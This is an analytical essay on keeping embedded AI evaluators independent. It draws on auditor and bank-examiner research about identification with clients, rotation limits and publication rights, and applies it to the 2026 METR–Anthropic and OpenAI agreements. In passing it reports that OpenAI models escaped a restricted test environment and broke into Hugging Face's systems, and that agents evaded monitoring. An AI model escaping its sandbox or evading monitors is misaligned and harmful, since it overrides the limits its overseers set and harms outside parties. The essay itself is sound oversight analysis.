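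Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma* describes an experiment in which Christopher Koch and Steven Salterio gave 144 experienced German auditors a case with accounting errors and difficult judgement calls. Auditors who felt more affinity for the client proposed smaller corrections. Salterio said he had never met an auditor who wanted a bribe, but had met many "who really identify with client management". Explicit pressure, such as a demand to waive further changes, also reduced the corrections, but auditors who felt that the pressure threatened their self-image as independent professionals proposed larger ones.

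In a survey of 198 auditors in Sweden, Neidermeyer and colleagues (2017) found that auditors were less objective when they saw the client's leadership as transformational, that is, as inspiring people to pursue a shared vision. Identification with the client explained only part of this effect. Several AI companies describe their work as a mission, so their evaluators may face a similar influence. Rotating evaluators would do little to reduce it if their next company had an equally inspiring leader.

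### Siding with an unfamiliar client

Auditors can start to favour a client they have only just encountered. Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience on Auditor Judgments*, ran two experiments in which auditors had no history with the client. Auditors who identified more strongly with the client, because they shared its values, agreed more with its preferred accounting. Reminding auditors of their professional identity removed this difference and made them more sceptical.

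Bauer's earlier thesis describes the design in more detail. In its first experiment, experienced auditors judged an ambiguous accounting question. Bauer gave some of them a strong sense of identity with the client and others a weak one, and reminded half of each group of their professional identity. Auditors with the stronger client identity sided with the client more, but only if they had not been reminded. The strength of an auditor's professional identity made no difference, even among those who had been reminded of it.

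The surveys might disagree because an auditor can feel deeply attached to the profession and still not be thinking about it while discussing a client's accounts. In the thesis's second experiment, the accounting question had a clear answer, and the results did not show whether client identity made any difference. This fits the idea that identification matters most when the evidence is ambiguous.

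Bauer's results weaken the case for rotation. If auditors side with a client because they share its values, a replacement with the same values will arrive with the same bias. AI evaluation may be especially prone to this. Many people become evaluators because they worry about dangerous AI, and the developer's safety staff often share that worry, so a new evaluator might feel at home among them within a day.

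However, identification that forms quickly may also fade once nothing in the situation prompts it. An embedded evaluator encounters such prompts every day, including the developer's offices and internal chat. *An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors* (Burt, 2014) cites research suggesting that shared interests and goals can turn a temporary identity into a lasting one. Rotation could still be useful if it removes evaluators before their identification becomes lasting, but it can't prevent them from identifying with the developer in the first few weeks.

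### Reminding overseers whom they work for

Other experiments support Bauer's remedy. In a 2002 study that Burt summarises, Ronald King found that communicating with a company's managers made people in the auditor's role favour the company and choose a cheaper, lower-quality audit. The bias disappeared when they spent time with fellow auditors before making their decisions.

Burt and Libby (2021), in *Organizational identity, professional identity salience and internal auditors' assessments*, studied internal auditors, who work for the company they check, as most monitors do. When the researchers made the auditors' professional identity more prominent, those who identified strongly with their employer judged weaknesses in its controls more severely. This suggests that reminding people of their professional identity can help when they can't rotate away from their employer.

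Burt also cites a 2008 experiment in which people behaved more honestly after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but many laboratories repeated it in 2018 and found no such effect. That result doesn't show that Bauer's reminders fail, because they concern a specific job rather than general morality. But it suggests that a company should test a reminder on its own overseers before relying on it.

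AI evaluators also have less of a profession to be reminded of. Auditors qualify through exams, belong to professional bodies and can lose their licence. AI evaluators come from software, academia, security and other fields, and no single code of conduct binds them all. A reminder might therefore have to refer to the people who rely on their work. For instance, before signing off on a finding, an evaluator could write down who will use it and what would happen to those people if it were too lenient.

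Contact with other evaluators may work better than a written prompt, because monitors who saw the same sentence above every log would probably stop reading it. King's auditors met colleagues just before making a decision, and an embedded evaluator could likewise discuss difficult findings with evaluators at other developers.

### Legal limits on how long people stay

Legislators and regulators in several fields limit how long the same person or firm may check the same subject. The table lists some of the main limits.

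| Who must move | Normal limit | Time away before returning |
|---|---|---|
| Lead audit partner of a listed company in the United States | 5 years | 5 years |
| Key audit partner of a listed company, bank or insurer in the European Union | 7 years | 3 years |
| Audit firm of a listed company, bank or insurer in the European Union | 10 years | 4 years |
| Lead examiner of a large American bank at the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | 5 years | Varies |
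| Resident inspector at an American nuclear power plant | 7 years | Varies |

European countries can let a company keep its audit firm for up to 20 years if it puts the work out to public tender, or up to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. American law requires audit partners to rotate but doesn't limit how long a company can keep the same firm.

The working conditions of nuclear inspectors most closely match those of embedded evaluators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors full-time at power plants, where they see the staff every day and can inspect without an invitation. Unlike AI evaluators, they work for a government agency that can impose penalties. Their expertise also stays useful longer, since a reactor may run for decades with much the same design.

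These limits appear to be compromises between independence and expertise. No study has shown that auditors lose their objectivity in the sixth year, or nuclear inspectors in the eighth, so an AI company can't simply copy one of the numbers.

### What happens when auditors change

Audit firms may miss more when they are new to a company. In 2004 Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy reported that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years of an audit firm's work for an American company than in the following years. They found no sign that fraud became more common when a firm had stayed for nine years or more. But these companies had not changed auditors because of a rotation rule. A company with something to hide may look for a new auditor, which would make new firms seem worse than they are.

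Italy is a better test, because it has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. Mara Cameran and colleagues reported in 2015 that incoming firms worked about 17% more hours than usual in the first year but charged about 16% less. Despite the extra hours, the quality of the companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later.

Changing only the partner seems to work better. In a 2014 study of compulsory partner rotation in China, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang used records of the corrections auditors had made to companies' draft accounts. They found that auditors made corrections more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The new partner may notice problems the old one missed, while the old one has a reason to fix problems before a successor reads the files.

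There is also some evidence against leaving partners in place for a long time. In 2006 Peter Carey and Roger Simnett reported on Australian audits from a period when partners did not have to rotate. Partners who had stayed with a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a troubled company might fail. This difference did not appear on every measure of audit quality, so long service may affect some judgements more than others.

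For AI, these studies support rotating individual evaluators while keeping their organisation in place. A new METR evaluator at Anthropic could read a predecessor's notes and ask colleagues how the internal systems work, whereas a new organisation might have to start again. But the new evaluator would also inherit METR's habits and its relationship with the company, so rotating individuals doesn't help when an organisation itself has become too close to a developer.

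### Two regulators for the same bank

State and federal regulators take turns supervising American banks that have a state charter. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) used this arrangement to compare the two. Each regulator supervises a bank for a fixed period on a schedule set in advance, so a bank in trouble can't put off the stricter one.

Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when federal supervisors were in charge. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, which suggests the leniency did some harm, although those states' economies may also have differed.

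Agarwal and colleagues compare federal and state regulators, but their study doesn't measure how long each examiner had known a bank, so it doesn't show that a fresh examiner is stricter. A federal examiner might have been returning to the same bank for years while the state examiner was new to it. They attribute some of the differences between the agencies to the local industry's influence over regulators and to the characteristics of supervisory staff.

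The study supports a different safeguard, which is to have a second organisation, whose staff have different loyalties, examine the same subject. If two organisations took turns evaluating an AI developer on a fixed schedule, readers of their reports could see whether one was consistently more lenient. The developer, like the banks, should have no say in which one evaluates it next.

### Personal strictness and private information

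Regular contact with a bank does seem to teach examiners things that outsiders can't see. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) analysed 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 2005 to 2023. Examiners rate each company from 1 (best) to 5. The researchers predicted these ratings from financial data and the company's previous rating, then measured how far each examiner's rating differed from the prediction.

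The prediction accounted for 70–80% of the variation in ratings. Examiners departed from it more when they had inspected a company on site and less when they were based at least 50 miles away. Both effects were small, at about 0.03 of a grade, or 12–15% of the average departure. The on-site effect appeared mainly at privately held companies, about which the public knows least. Beyhaghi and colleagues therefore think on-site examiners depart from the prediction because they know more.

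This is probably right, but their measure can't rule out sympathy. For this comparison they counted only the size of each departure from the predicted rating, so an examiner who gave a bank too good a grade out of friendship would look much like one who had discovered a hidden strength. The prediction also includes the previous rating, so if an examiner has been too generous for years, this year's rating will look normal.

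Examiners also differed in strictness. Those who had rated other banks more harshly than predicted tended to do the same at the next bank, where about a quarter of the difference persisted. A verdict may therefore change after rotation just because the new overseer is stricter, even if the old one had not drifted. To distinguish drift from a difference in strictness, an AI company could have the outgoing and incoming overseers independently judge the same records before the handover, including records from a system neither knows.

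Examiners as a group also became more or less strict over time. Compared with the prediction, they were most lenient during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and strictest in 2014, after Congress had tightened the rules. Rotating examiners among banks can't correct a change that affects every examiner. If all AI evaluators became more lenient as models improved, a replacement from the same field would probably be just as lenient.

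An examiner's rating one grade harsher than predicted led a bank to shrink its assets by 5.9%, while unexpected leniency was followed by slightly more bad loans. Harsher ratings still had an effect after the researchers allowed for each examiner's usual strictness, which suggests that the ratings contained real information. Rotation may remove some bias, but it risks losing this kind of knowledge.

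### Case managers who never had to move

*Bank Supervision*, a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined whether three American bank regulators acted promptly on problems they had found. Two large banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, had failed the year before. The GAO interviewed 109 bank examiners.

GAO found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) let case managers for large banks stay in the same assignment indefinitely, while the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency rotated people in similar roles every five years. The FDIC's own five-year limit covered only people who led examinations and regularly worked at the bank. It did not cover case managers because they were not always on site, even though they were a bank's main point of contact and had a large say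 in how the agency dealt with it.

Examiners at two banks described biased behaviour by case managers, including possibly improper informal meetings with the banks. Some examiners also said managers had changed or deleted their findings without consulting them. These accounts are worrying, but they don't show that long service caused the problem, because GAO did not compare case managers who had stayed two years with those who had stayed ten.

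The FDIC rejected GAO's recommendation to rotate case managers. GAO stood by it, and GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter of 8 June to the FDIC's chairman, still listed it as open. By then the FDIC had adopted another GAO recommendation, to make managers consult the examination team before substantially changing its findings. This requirement addresses the deleted findings more directly than rotation would, because a newly assigned manager could also delete a finding.

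Staff shortages may make rotation harder. American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* reports that the FDIC lost about 20% of its staff in 2025, with similar losses in the office that supervises complex banks. An agency this short of staff may be reluctant to move the examiners who know a bank best. The cuts can't explain the FDIC's original objection, which came before them.

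The Federal Reserve's experience also shows the limits of rotation. The Fed requires its examiners to rotate, and they had identified many weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank, but it took no enforcement action until the bank was close to collapse. GAO thinks a lack of enforceable rules on management and risk may have contributed to the delay. Likewise, rotating evaluators won't make an AI system safer if nobody has to act on what they find.

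### What rotation would cost an AI evaluation team

Suppose six evaluators work inside an AI developer, and each needs four months to learn the job before doing anything useful. On two-year terms, they spend four of every 24 months learning, so the team loses 17% of its time, the equivalent of one evaluator. On one-year terms, it loses 33%, or two evaluators. These invented figures are slightly pessimistic, because most newcomers contribute something in their first few months. If they worked at half speed while learning, the losses would fall to 8% and 17%.

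The team also loses something by not rotating, if evaluators drift. Suppose that drift begins on the first day and wastes another half a percentage point of an evaluator's work each month. An evaluator would then waste 12% by the end of two years, and 6% on average over the term. If L is the learning time in months, T the length of the term and g the monthly drift, the total loss is roughly

loss = L/T + gT/2

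The first part shrinks as terms get longer, and the second part grows. The table shows the result for four term lengths.

| Length of term | Lost to learning | Lost to drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 3% | 36% |
| 2 years | 17% | 6% | 23% |
| 3 years and 4 months | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 years | 7% | 15% | 22% |

The loss is smallest when T is the square root of 2L/g, which is 40 months here. If drift were four times as fast, the best term would be 20 months, and if it were a quarter as fast, 80 months. Nobody has measured how fast AI evaluators drift, so a company can't yet use the formula to choose a term. But the table shows that the loss is large for a very short term, and about the same for any term between two and five years under these assumptions.

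The formula treats all drift as gradual. If Bauer is right that people can take a client's side at once, part of the loss is there from the start, however long the term. The formula also assumes that evaluators stop improving after four months. If they keep getting better at finding problems, the best term is longer than the formula gives.

Staggered terms reduce the disruption. With six evaluators on two-year terms, one can leave every four months, so the team always has five people who know the job and one who is learning. If all six left together, the average loss would still be 17%, but for four months nobody would know the systems well, and a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could release a model then.

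Newcomers to a staggered team learn partly from their colleagues. This saves time but may teach them to see things as the team does, so a written record of their first impressions would be especially useful. A month's overlap between each evaluator and their successor would add about 4% to the cost of two-year terms, but it would give them time to judge the same records and so separate drift from personal strictness.

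### A small field and short-lived models

Few people can do this work. A team of six on two-year terms needs three new evaluators a year, and four developers with teams of that size would need twelve. Evaluators could instead rotate among the developers, but each would then arrive knowing a competitor's secrets. A gap between assignments would make some of those secrets less valuable, but it would also leave fewer evaluators available.

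Rotation may also push evaluators into jobs at the companies they used to check. In *When the client is a former auditor*, Daoust and Malsch studied 36 former auditors who had gone to work for audited companies. These former auditors used their knowledge and contacts to influence the audit, for example by filtering what the auditors saw, bonding with them and coaching them. A former evaluator would know which questions the new team was likely to ask and how much evidence it would accept. If every term ends with a search for a new job, more evaluators may go easy on the developer in the hope of working there. An evaluation organisation can reduce this risk by guaranteeing its staff another post when a term ends.

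Rotation doesn't necessarily end friendships. An evaluator who moves from one developer to another may still see the first developer's engineers at conferences or share a house with one of them. Rotation works best when people at the new organization have few social ties to people at the old one, which is easier to arrange for bank examiners in a large country than in a field where many people know each other.

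Rotation probably suits monitors and red-teamers better than model-welfare teams. A company can move monitors from one of its models to another, which may weaken their loyalty to a model but not to their employer. It can do the same with red-teamers, who would also gain some variety. Model-welfare teams may have only a few members, so a company that moves one of them could lose much of its knowledge of the subject. Such a team would probably benefit more from an outside second opinion than from fixed terms.

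AI developers also replace their models much faster than auditors replace clients. An evaluator on a two-year term may see several generations of a model, and much of what they learn about each will soon be out of date. Rotation therefore loses less expertise, because a veteran has to study the new model too. But the veteran still knows the company's internal tools, its staff and the way it usually explains failures, all of which take time to learn.

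When a new model arrives, evaluators still work with the same engineers, and they may stay attached to a character that the developer carries over from the previous version. A limit of two years per model would never take effect if the developer replaced its models every few months. The wording of a rule can also exempt people it ought to cover, as it did with the FDIC's case managers. The limit should therefore count all the time someone works with a developer, whatever the developer calls its latest model and whether or not that person works in its offices.

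## Embedded evaluators: contracts, publication rights and other structural safeguards

Rotation limits how long an evaluator stays, while a contract sets what the evaluator may see and publish, and what happens when the developer dislikes a finding. AI developers began agreeing such contracts with outside organisations in autumn 2026. Most terms protect evaluators from pressure by the developer, but few address how a year in the developer's offices might affect their judgement.

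### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar promise. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

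Anthropic's first new partner was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay the firm that evaluates it, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

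The six METR staff who moved into Anthropic in October have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Sizov (2026) describes their terms in detail in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and in early discussions with several other possible evaluators.

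In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour), the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

The table compares the main terms. Companies charge for using a model by the token, a unit of text, so free tokens mean free use of the model.

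| | METR at Anthropic | Four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Payment | None, but METR uses free tokens | METR takes no money from AI companies; Apollo normally charges a market price |
| Publication | METR decides, and Anthropic has no veto | Each organisation publishes independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
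| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information |
| Length of stay | No apparent limit | No apparent limit |
| Personal ties | METR discloses conflicts of interest it can't remove | Apparently left to each organisation's own rules |

### Working as a colleague

Embedded evaluators are more likely to identify with the company and its people than with its models, mainly because they deal more with people. METR's evaluator in the March pilot attacked monitoring software. For an assessment METR published in November, its staff analysed figures on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Neither job required long conversations with Claude about itself.

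Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. This is sensible, since engineers who treat an evaluator as an intruder will probably explain less. But it also makes it easier for the evaluator to feel like a colleague. An evaluator who uses a company laptop and reads internal messages will hear about a failed training run when everyone else does. If a newspaper then attacks the company's safeguards, the evaluator may know that some of the criticism is unfair, and may mind it more than an outsider would.

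The evaluator's duties may strengthen their identification with the company. Amodei wants embedded evaluators both to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments and to help assess whether its models and training methods are aligned, meaning that they produce the behaviour people intended. An evaluator who helps the company's safety staff with a problem that worries them both has good reason to feel part of the same effort. Bauer's auditors sided with unfamiliar clients who shared their values, so this identification could start early.

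### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. The table gives their recommendations. The last column is an inference from the evidence on auditors and field researchers.

| Question | Recommendation | Likely effect on evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and model alignment | A wide remit brings them into contact with more teams, including some with no wish to befriend them |
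| How should they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, with access on a par with employees in similar jobs | Interviews and shared message channels create ties; logs mostly don't |
| How long should they stay? | Continuously | Ties have longer to form |
| When should assessments happen? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or changes | Investigations are a chance to bring in people who don't know the company |
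| What terms should apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance | Evaluators have less need to stay on good terms with their hosts |
| What should they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter | Outsiders can check their judgement |
| Where can they take serious concerns? | To a senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government | Hosts can't simply ignore a finding |

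Charnock and colleagues also want developers to give evaluators any further information they request, or explain the refusal. This could reduce the temptation to trade leniency for access, because an evaluator with a contractual right to see a log doesn't need the developer's goodwill to get it.

### Continuous access and long exposure

Charnock and colleagues' recommendation that evaluators stay continuously is the hardest to reconcile with worries about drift. If identification grows with exposure, continuous access gives it the most time to grow. They recommend it because AI systems change so quickly. Evaluators who stay can investigate a concern as it arises and check months later whether a repair still works. They accept periodic visits only as a stopgap where continuous access isn't yet feasible.

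Short visits have also gone badly in some respects. In July and August 2026, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. More time would have helped with the analysis, but a developer could lift the limits on access as easily for a six-day visit as for a permanent team.

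One compromise is to rotate individual evaluators while their organisation stays, but few people are available to replace them. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, so if all six people at Anthropic come from that group, they make up about a quarter of it. Their replacements would often be their friends, who had been hearing about Anthropic for months.

Evaluators could also keep their access but spend less time on site. Charnock and colleagues note that embedded evaluators could in theory work remotely, but they prefer on-site work because it makes conversations with staff easier, gives evaluators more context and allows tighter security. A team might spend the first half of each month at the developer's offices and the second half at its own, analysing records and writing, which would halve its informal contact with engineers. This would work only if the developer let evaluators see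 enough of its records remotely, which it may refuse to do for its most sensitive systems.

### Pay, shares and other business

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and other experts published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its first condition, an AI company may not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with the evaluator, or make any reward depend on the evaluator's findings. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also rules out pay that depends on findings. The only money Apollo accepts from companies it evaluates is payment for evaluation contracts, not grants or investments.

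Like Anthropic's ban on holding equity, these rules deal with self-interest. They don't stop an evaluator from softening a report to spare an engineer they like.

The ban on other business may exclude more organisations than the ban on contingent pay. For instance, Accenture helps companies and governments adopt AI, so it may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the firms that make the leading models, whatever Anthropic pays it for evaluation. An evaluator at Accenture could be indifferent to Anthropic and still know that colleagues in another department would prefer a lenient report.

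Evaluators disagree about whether to accept ordinary pay from AI companies. Apollo asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to develop into an established industry, as auditing has. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but makes significant use of free tokens. Both approaches leave the evaluator with something to lose. A firm that depends on fees will want another contract even if its current fee doesn't depend on its findings, and a team that relies on free tokens would work more slowly without them.

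A common fund could make evaluators less dependent on the developers whose systems they evaluate. If every developer paid into it and someone else chose the evaluators, no developer could punish an evaluator by giving the next contract to a rival. The fund could also pay for evaluators' tokens at the normal price.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest protecting the developer's secrets with cooling-off periods, during which departing evaluators may not take certain jobs. If these included jobs at the developer itself, evaluators would also have less incentive to impress it, though a long ban might deter good people from becoming evaluators.

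### Recusal and personal ties

Recusal means that someone with a conflict of interest stays out of the decision. Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Its published rules don't mention friends, partners or housemates. The Forum's letter covers such relationships only through a general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.

Rules about friendship are hard to write. If nobody could evaluate a company where they had a friend, a field this small might run out of evaluators. Disclosure avoids that problem but doesn't change the evaluator's judgement. A reasonable compromise would be to let the relationship determine how much of the work an evaluator is recused from. An evaluator who shares a house with an engineer on the monitoring team could examine security permissions and leave monitoring to a colleague. Someone married to a senior executive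 should probably not evaluate that company at all.

Recusal also works best for ties that exist before the evaluator arrives. Many friendships will begin on the job, so a declaration of ties made in the first week soon goes out of date. Evaluators could renew it with each quarterly report. Their own organisation could read the details in confidence and publish whatever bears on a finding. Evaluators would be more likely to answer honestly if they didn't have to list every friend in public.

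The Forum's letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to formalise conditions for evaluators and links to early uses of it by METR, Transluce and SecureBio, but says far more work is necessary. The letter's own five conditions don't limit how long an evaluator may stay or suggest checking whether long-serving evaluators have become more lenient. Employees of all three early adopters signed the letter in a personal capacity. They know the work well, but they also have an interest in conditions their organisations can meet.

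### Evaluators who disagree in public

The letter's second condition is that companies embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree with one another and with the company's employees. A second organisation can notice when the first has drifted as a whole. Individual evaluators may also be more careful about what they omit if a competitor might publish it.

OpenAI's four agreements don't necessarily provide this check. Each organisation works within its own agreed scope, and if one studies agents' conduct while another studies models' inner workings, neither can say much about the other's conclusions. At least one important question should go to two teams, who answer it separately before comparing results.

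The second team is less useful if it resembles the first. Suppose that each of two teams has a probability p of missing a serious problem, and that r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Then

chance that both miss it = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If each team has a 20% chance of missing a problem, two teams whose errors are independent will both miss it 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, that rises to 12%, and with a correlation of 1 it is 20%, the same as for one team alone. Nobody knows the real correlation between AI evaluators' errors. But many evaluators worry about the same risks and know the same people, so a third team with a different background might help more than one made up of their friends.

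Publishing disagreements also has a drawback, because a developer could quote whichever evaluator it preferred and call the matter unsettled. The teams should therefore explain what evidence would resolve their disagreement, and the developer should have to say why it followed one team over the other.

### A supervisor outside the building

A supervisor at the evaluator's own organisation who seldom visits the developer could help counter the effects of daily contact. The supervisor could compare the evaluator's first impressions with the latest draft and ask why a finding that was alarming at first is now only a footnote. The evaluator could also call someone who doesn't work with the developer's engineers after an awkward meeting with them. King's experiment with people in the auditor's role suggests that regular contact with the evaluator's own organisation may be worthwhile even when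 there is nothing specific to discuss.

Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting what evaluators can take off site. This protects the developer's trade secrets, but the evaluators' supervisor might then have to judge a draft without seeing the evidence behind it. The contract should therefore name one or two people at the home organisation who may see everything the team sees. If they have to do this in a reading room at the developer, one day a month there is unlikely to make them identify with the company.

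The supervisor also needs some social distance from the developer. METR has been working from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, so a supervisor there might eat lunch with such staff, as the evaluators do. An experienced auditor or nuclear inspector from elsewhere could do part of the job. They wouldn't catch a mistake about how a model works, but they could ask whether the team had accepted an explanation without checking it.

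### Publication and redaction

Anthropic's earlier agreements gave it much more control over what evaluators published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under terms that let the company veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. After hearing its comments, METR made only minor changes, which did not affect the conclusions. But even an unused veto can influence a draft, because the writers may leave out whatever seems likely to provoke it.

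Under the October terms, Anthropic can't block publication. It may require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it doesn't reveal what they covered.

This protects evaluators who want to object, but an evaluator who has come to trust the company may find its redactions reasonable. The outside supervisor could review the same redactions and record a separate opinion. If the supervisor kept objecting to redactions that the team had accepted, the organisation would have reason to look more closely at the team.

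In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views. Those scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the company, and a developer would find it much harder to get away with choosing an overly friendly team. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

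Publishing the evidence may be the best of these safeguards against identification, because it doesn't depend on the evaluators noticing anything about themselves. But while readers can reinterpret the published evidence, they can't see what the evaluators never collected. Miller reported in 1952 that over-rapport had led him to drop his most penetrating questions. Evaluators should therefore also publish the questions they originally planned to ask, with a reason for each one they dropped.

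### A route to escalate

Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to evaluators' findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another supervisory body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would also publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. Later, evaluators could take the worst unresolved cases to a government.

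The Forum, too, asks for direct contact with boards in its letter. It also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report. These measures help someone who has seen a problem and is afraid to report it, or who has reported it and got no reply. They don't restore the judgement of someone who no longer regards it as a problem.

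A formal reporting route may still help a little with the problem of friendship. If the contract requires evaluators to refer every finding above a certain severity to the board, they don't have to choose between a friend and the rule, and the friend has less reason to feel betrayed. But evaluators still decide how severe a finding is, so a sympathetic one could rate it just below the threshold. The outside supervisor should therefore re-rate a sample of the findings just below it.

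### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges published the critique of METR in September 2026, a month before the six evaluators moved in. Besides the social ties between METR's staff and employees of AI companies, Gyges raises objections about size, money and power. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The free tokens are worth money, even though METR doesn't sell them. Anthropic invited METR in, so it can end METR's access.

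Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to people with a stake in Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND, which had received money from the foundation Coefficient Giving. The foundation's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that the foundation expected RAND to pass the money to METR, but admits to having no proof.

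The funding argument is the weakest of these as evidence of bias, since the money passed through another institution and nobody has shown that it came with conditions. The point about power is much stronger. The October terms stop Anthropic from blocking a report, but a right to publish is of limited use to evaluators who have lost their access. A contract that set a minimum term and required the developer to explain publicly why it had ended the arrangement would discourage the developer from expelling evaluators.

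Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR could do this without Anthropic's permission. Accountants have long dealt with conflicts such as an auditor having lived with or dated a client's employee, and their review would give readers stronger assurance than METR's own disclosure, although it was candid.

These doubts extend beyond METR. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports questions about the independence of the whole evaluation field and the state of its science.

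The main reply to the critics is that outsiders without access see too little. Most earlier evaluators tested models through an external interface, so they couldn't check whether a company's staff follow up alerts or whether its internal agents can get around their restrictions. Charnock and colleagues point to incidents in which agents evaded monitoring or reached outside systems before anyone independent had properly examined the safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

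This reply justifies access, but it doesn't show that METR should be the organisation to have it. Gyges would prefer overseers with legal powers that Anthropic couldn't revoke. A government inspector would meet that objection but would still work beside the same engineers every day. Legal powers would make the inspector harder to intimidate but would do much less to prevent friendships, which is why bank regulators rotate their examiners as well as giving them powers.

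### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

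METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

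METR gave both explanations, though an evaluator who had grown fond of Anthropic might have mentioned only the second, which is more flattering to the company. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

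METR had faced less difficulty earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of them had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The November subject was more sensitive because competitors want details of how a company speeds up its research. Companies may therefore redact most heavily on the questions where outsiders most need the evidence.

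The right to disclose redactions worked as intended, because readers of the November assessment know how much is missing. But Cotra wrote in an essay published six weeks before the assessment that a careful reader of METR's report on the Hugging Face incident could interpret it about as well as its authors could. The November assessment falls well short of that standard, because no outsider could say the same of it.

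The headline figure is weak evidence about METR's independence either way, because a loyal evaluator and an impartial one could both have arrived at it. Rapid progress alarms people who fear losing control of AI, but it also makes Anthropic look ahead of its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats the result as a grave warning and observes that it matches what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying.

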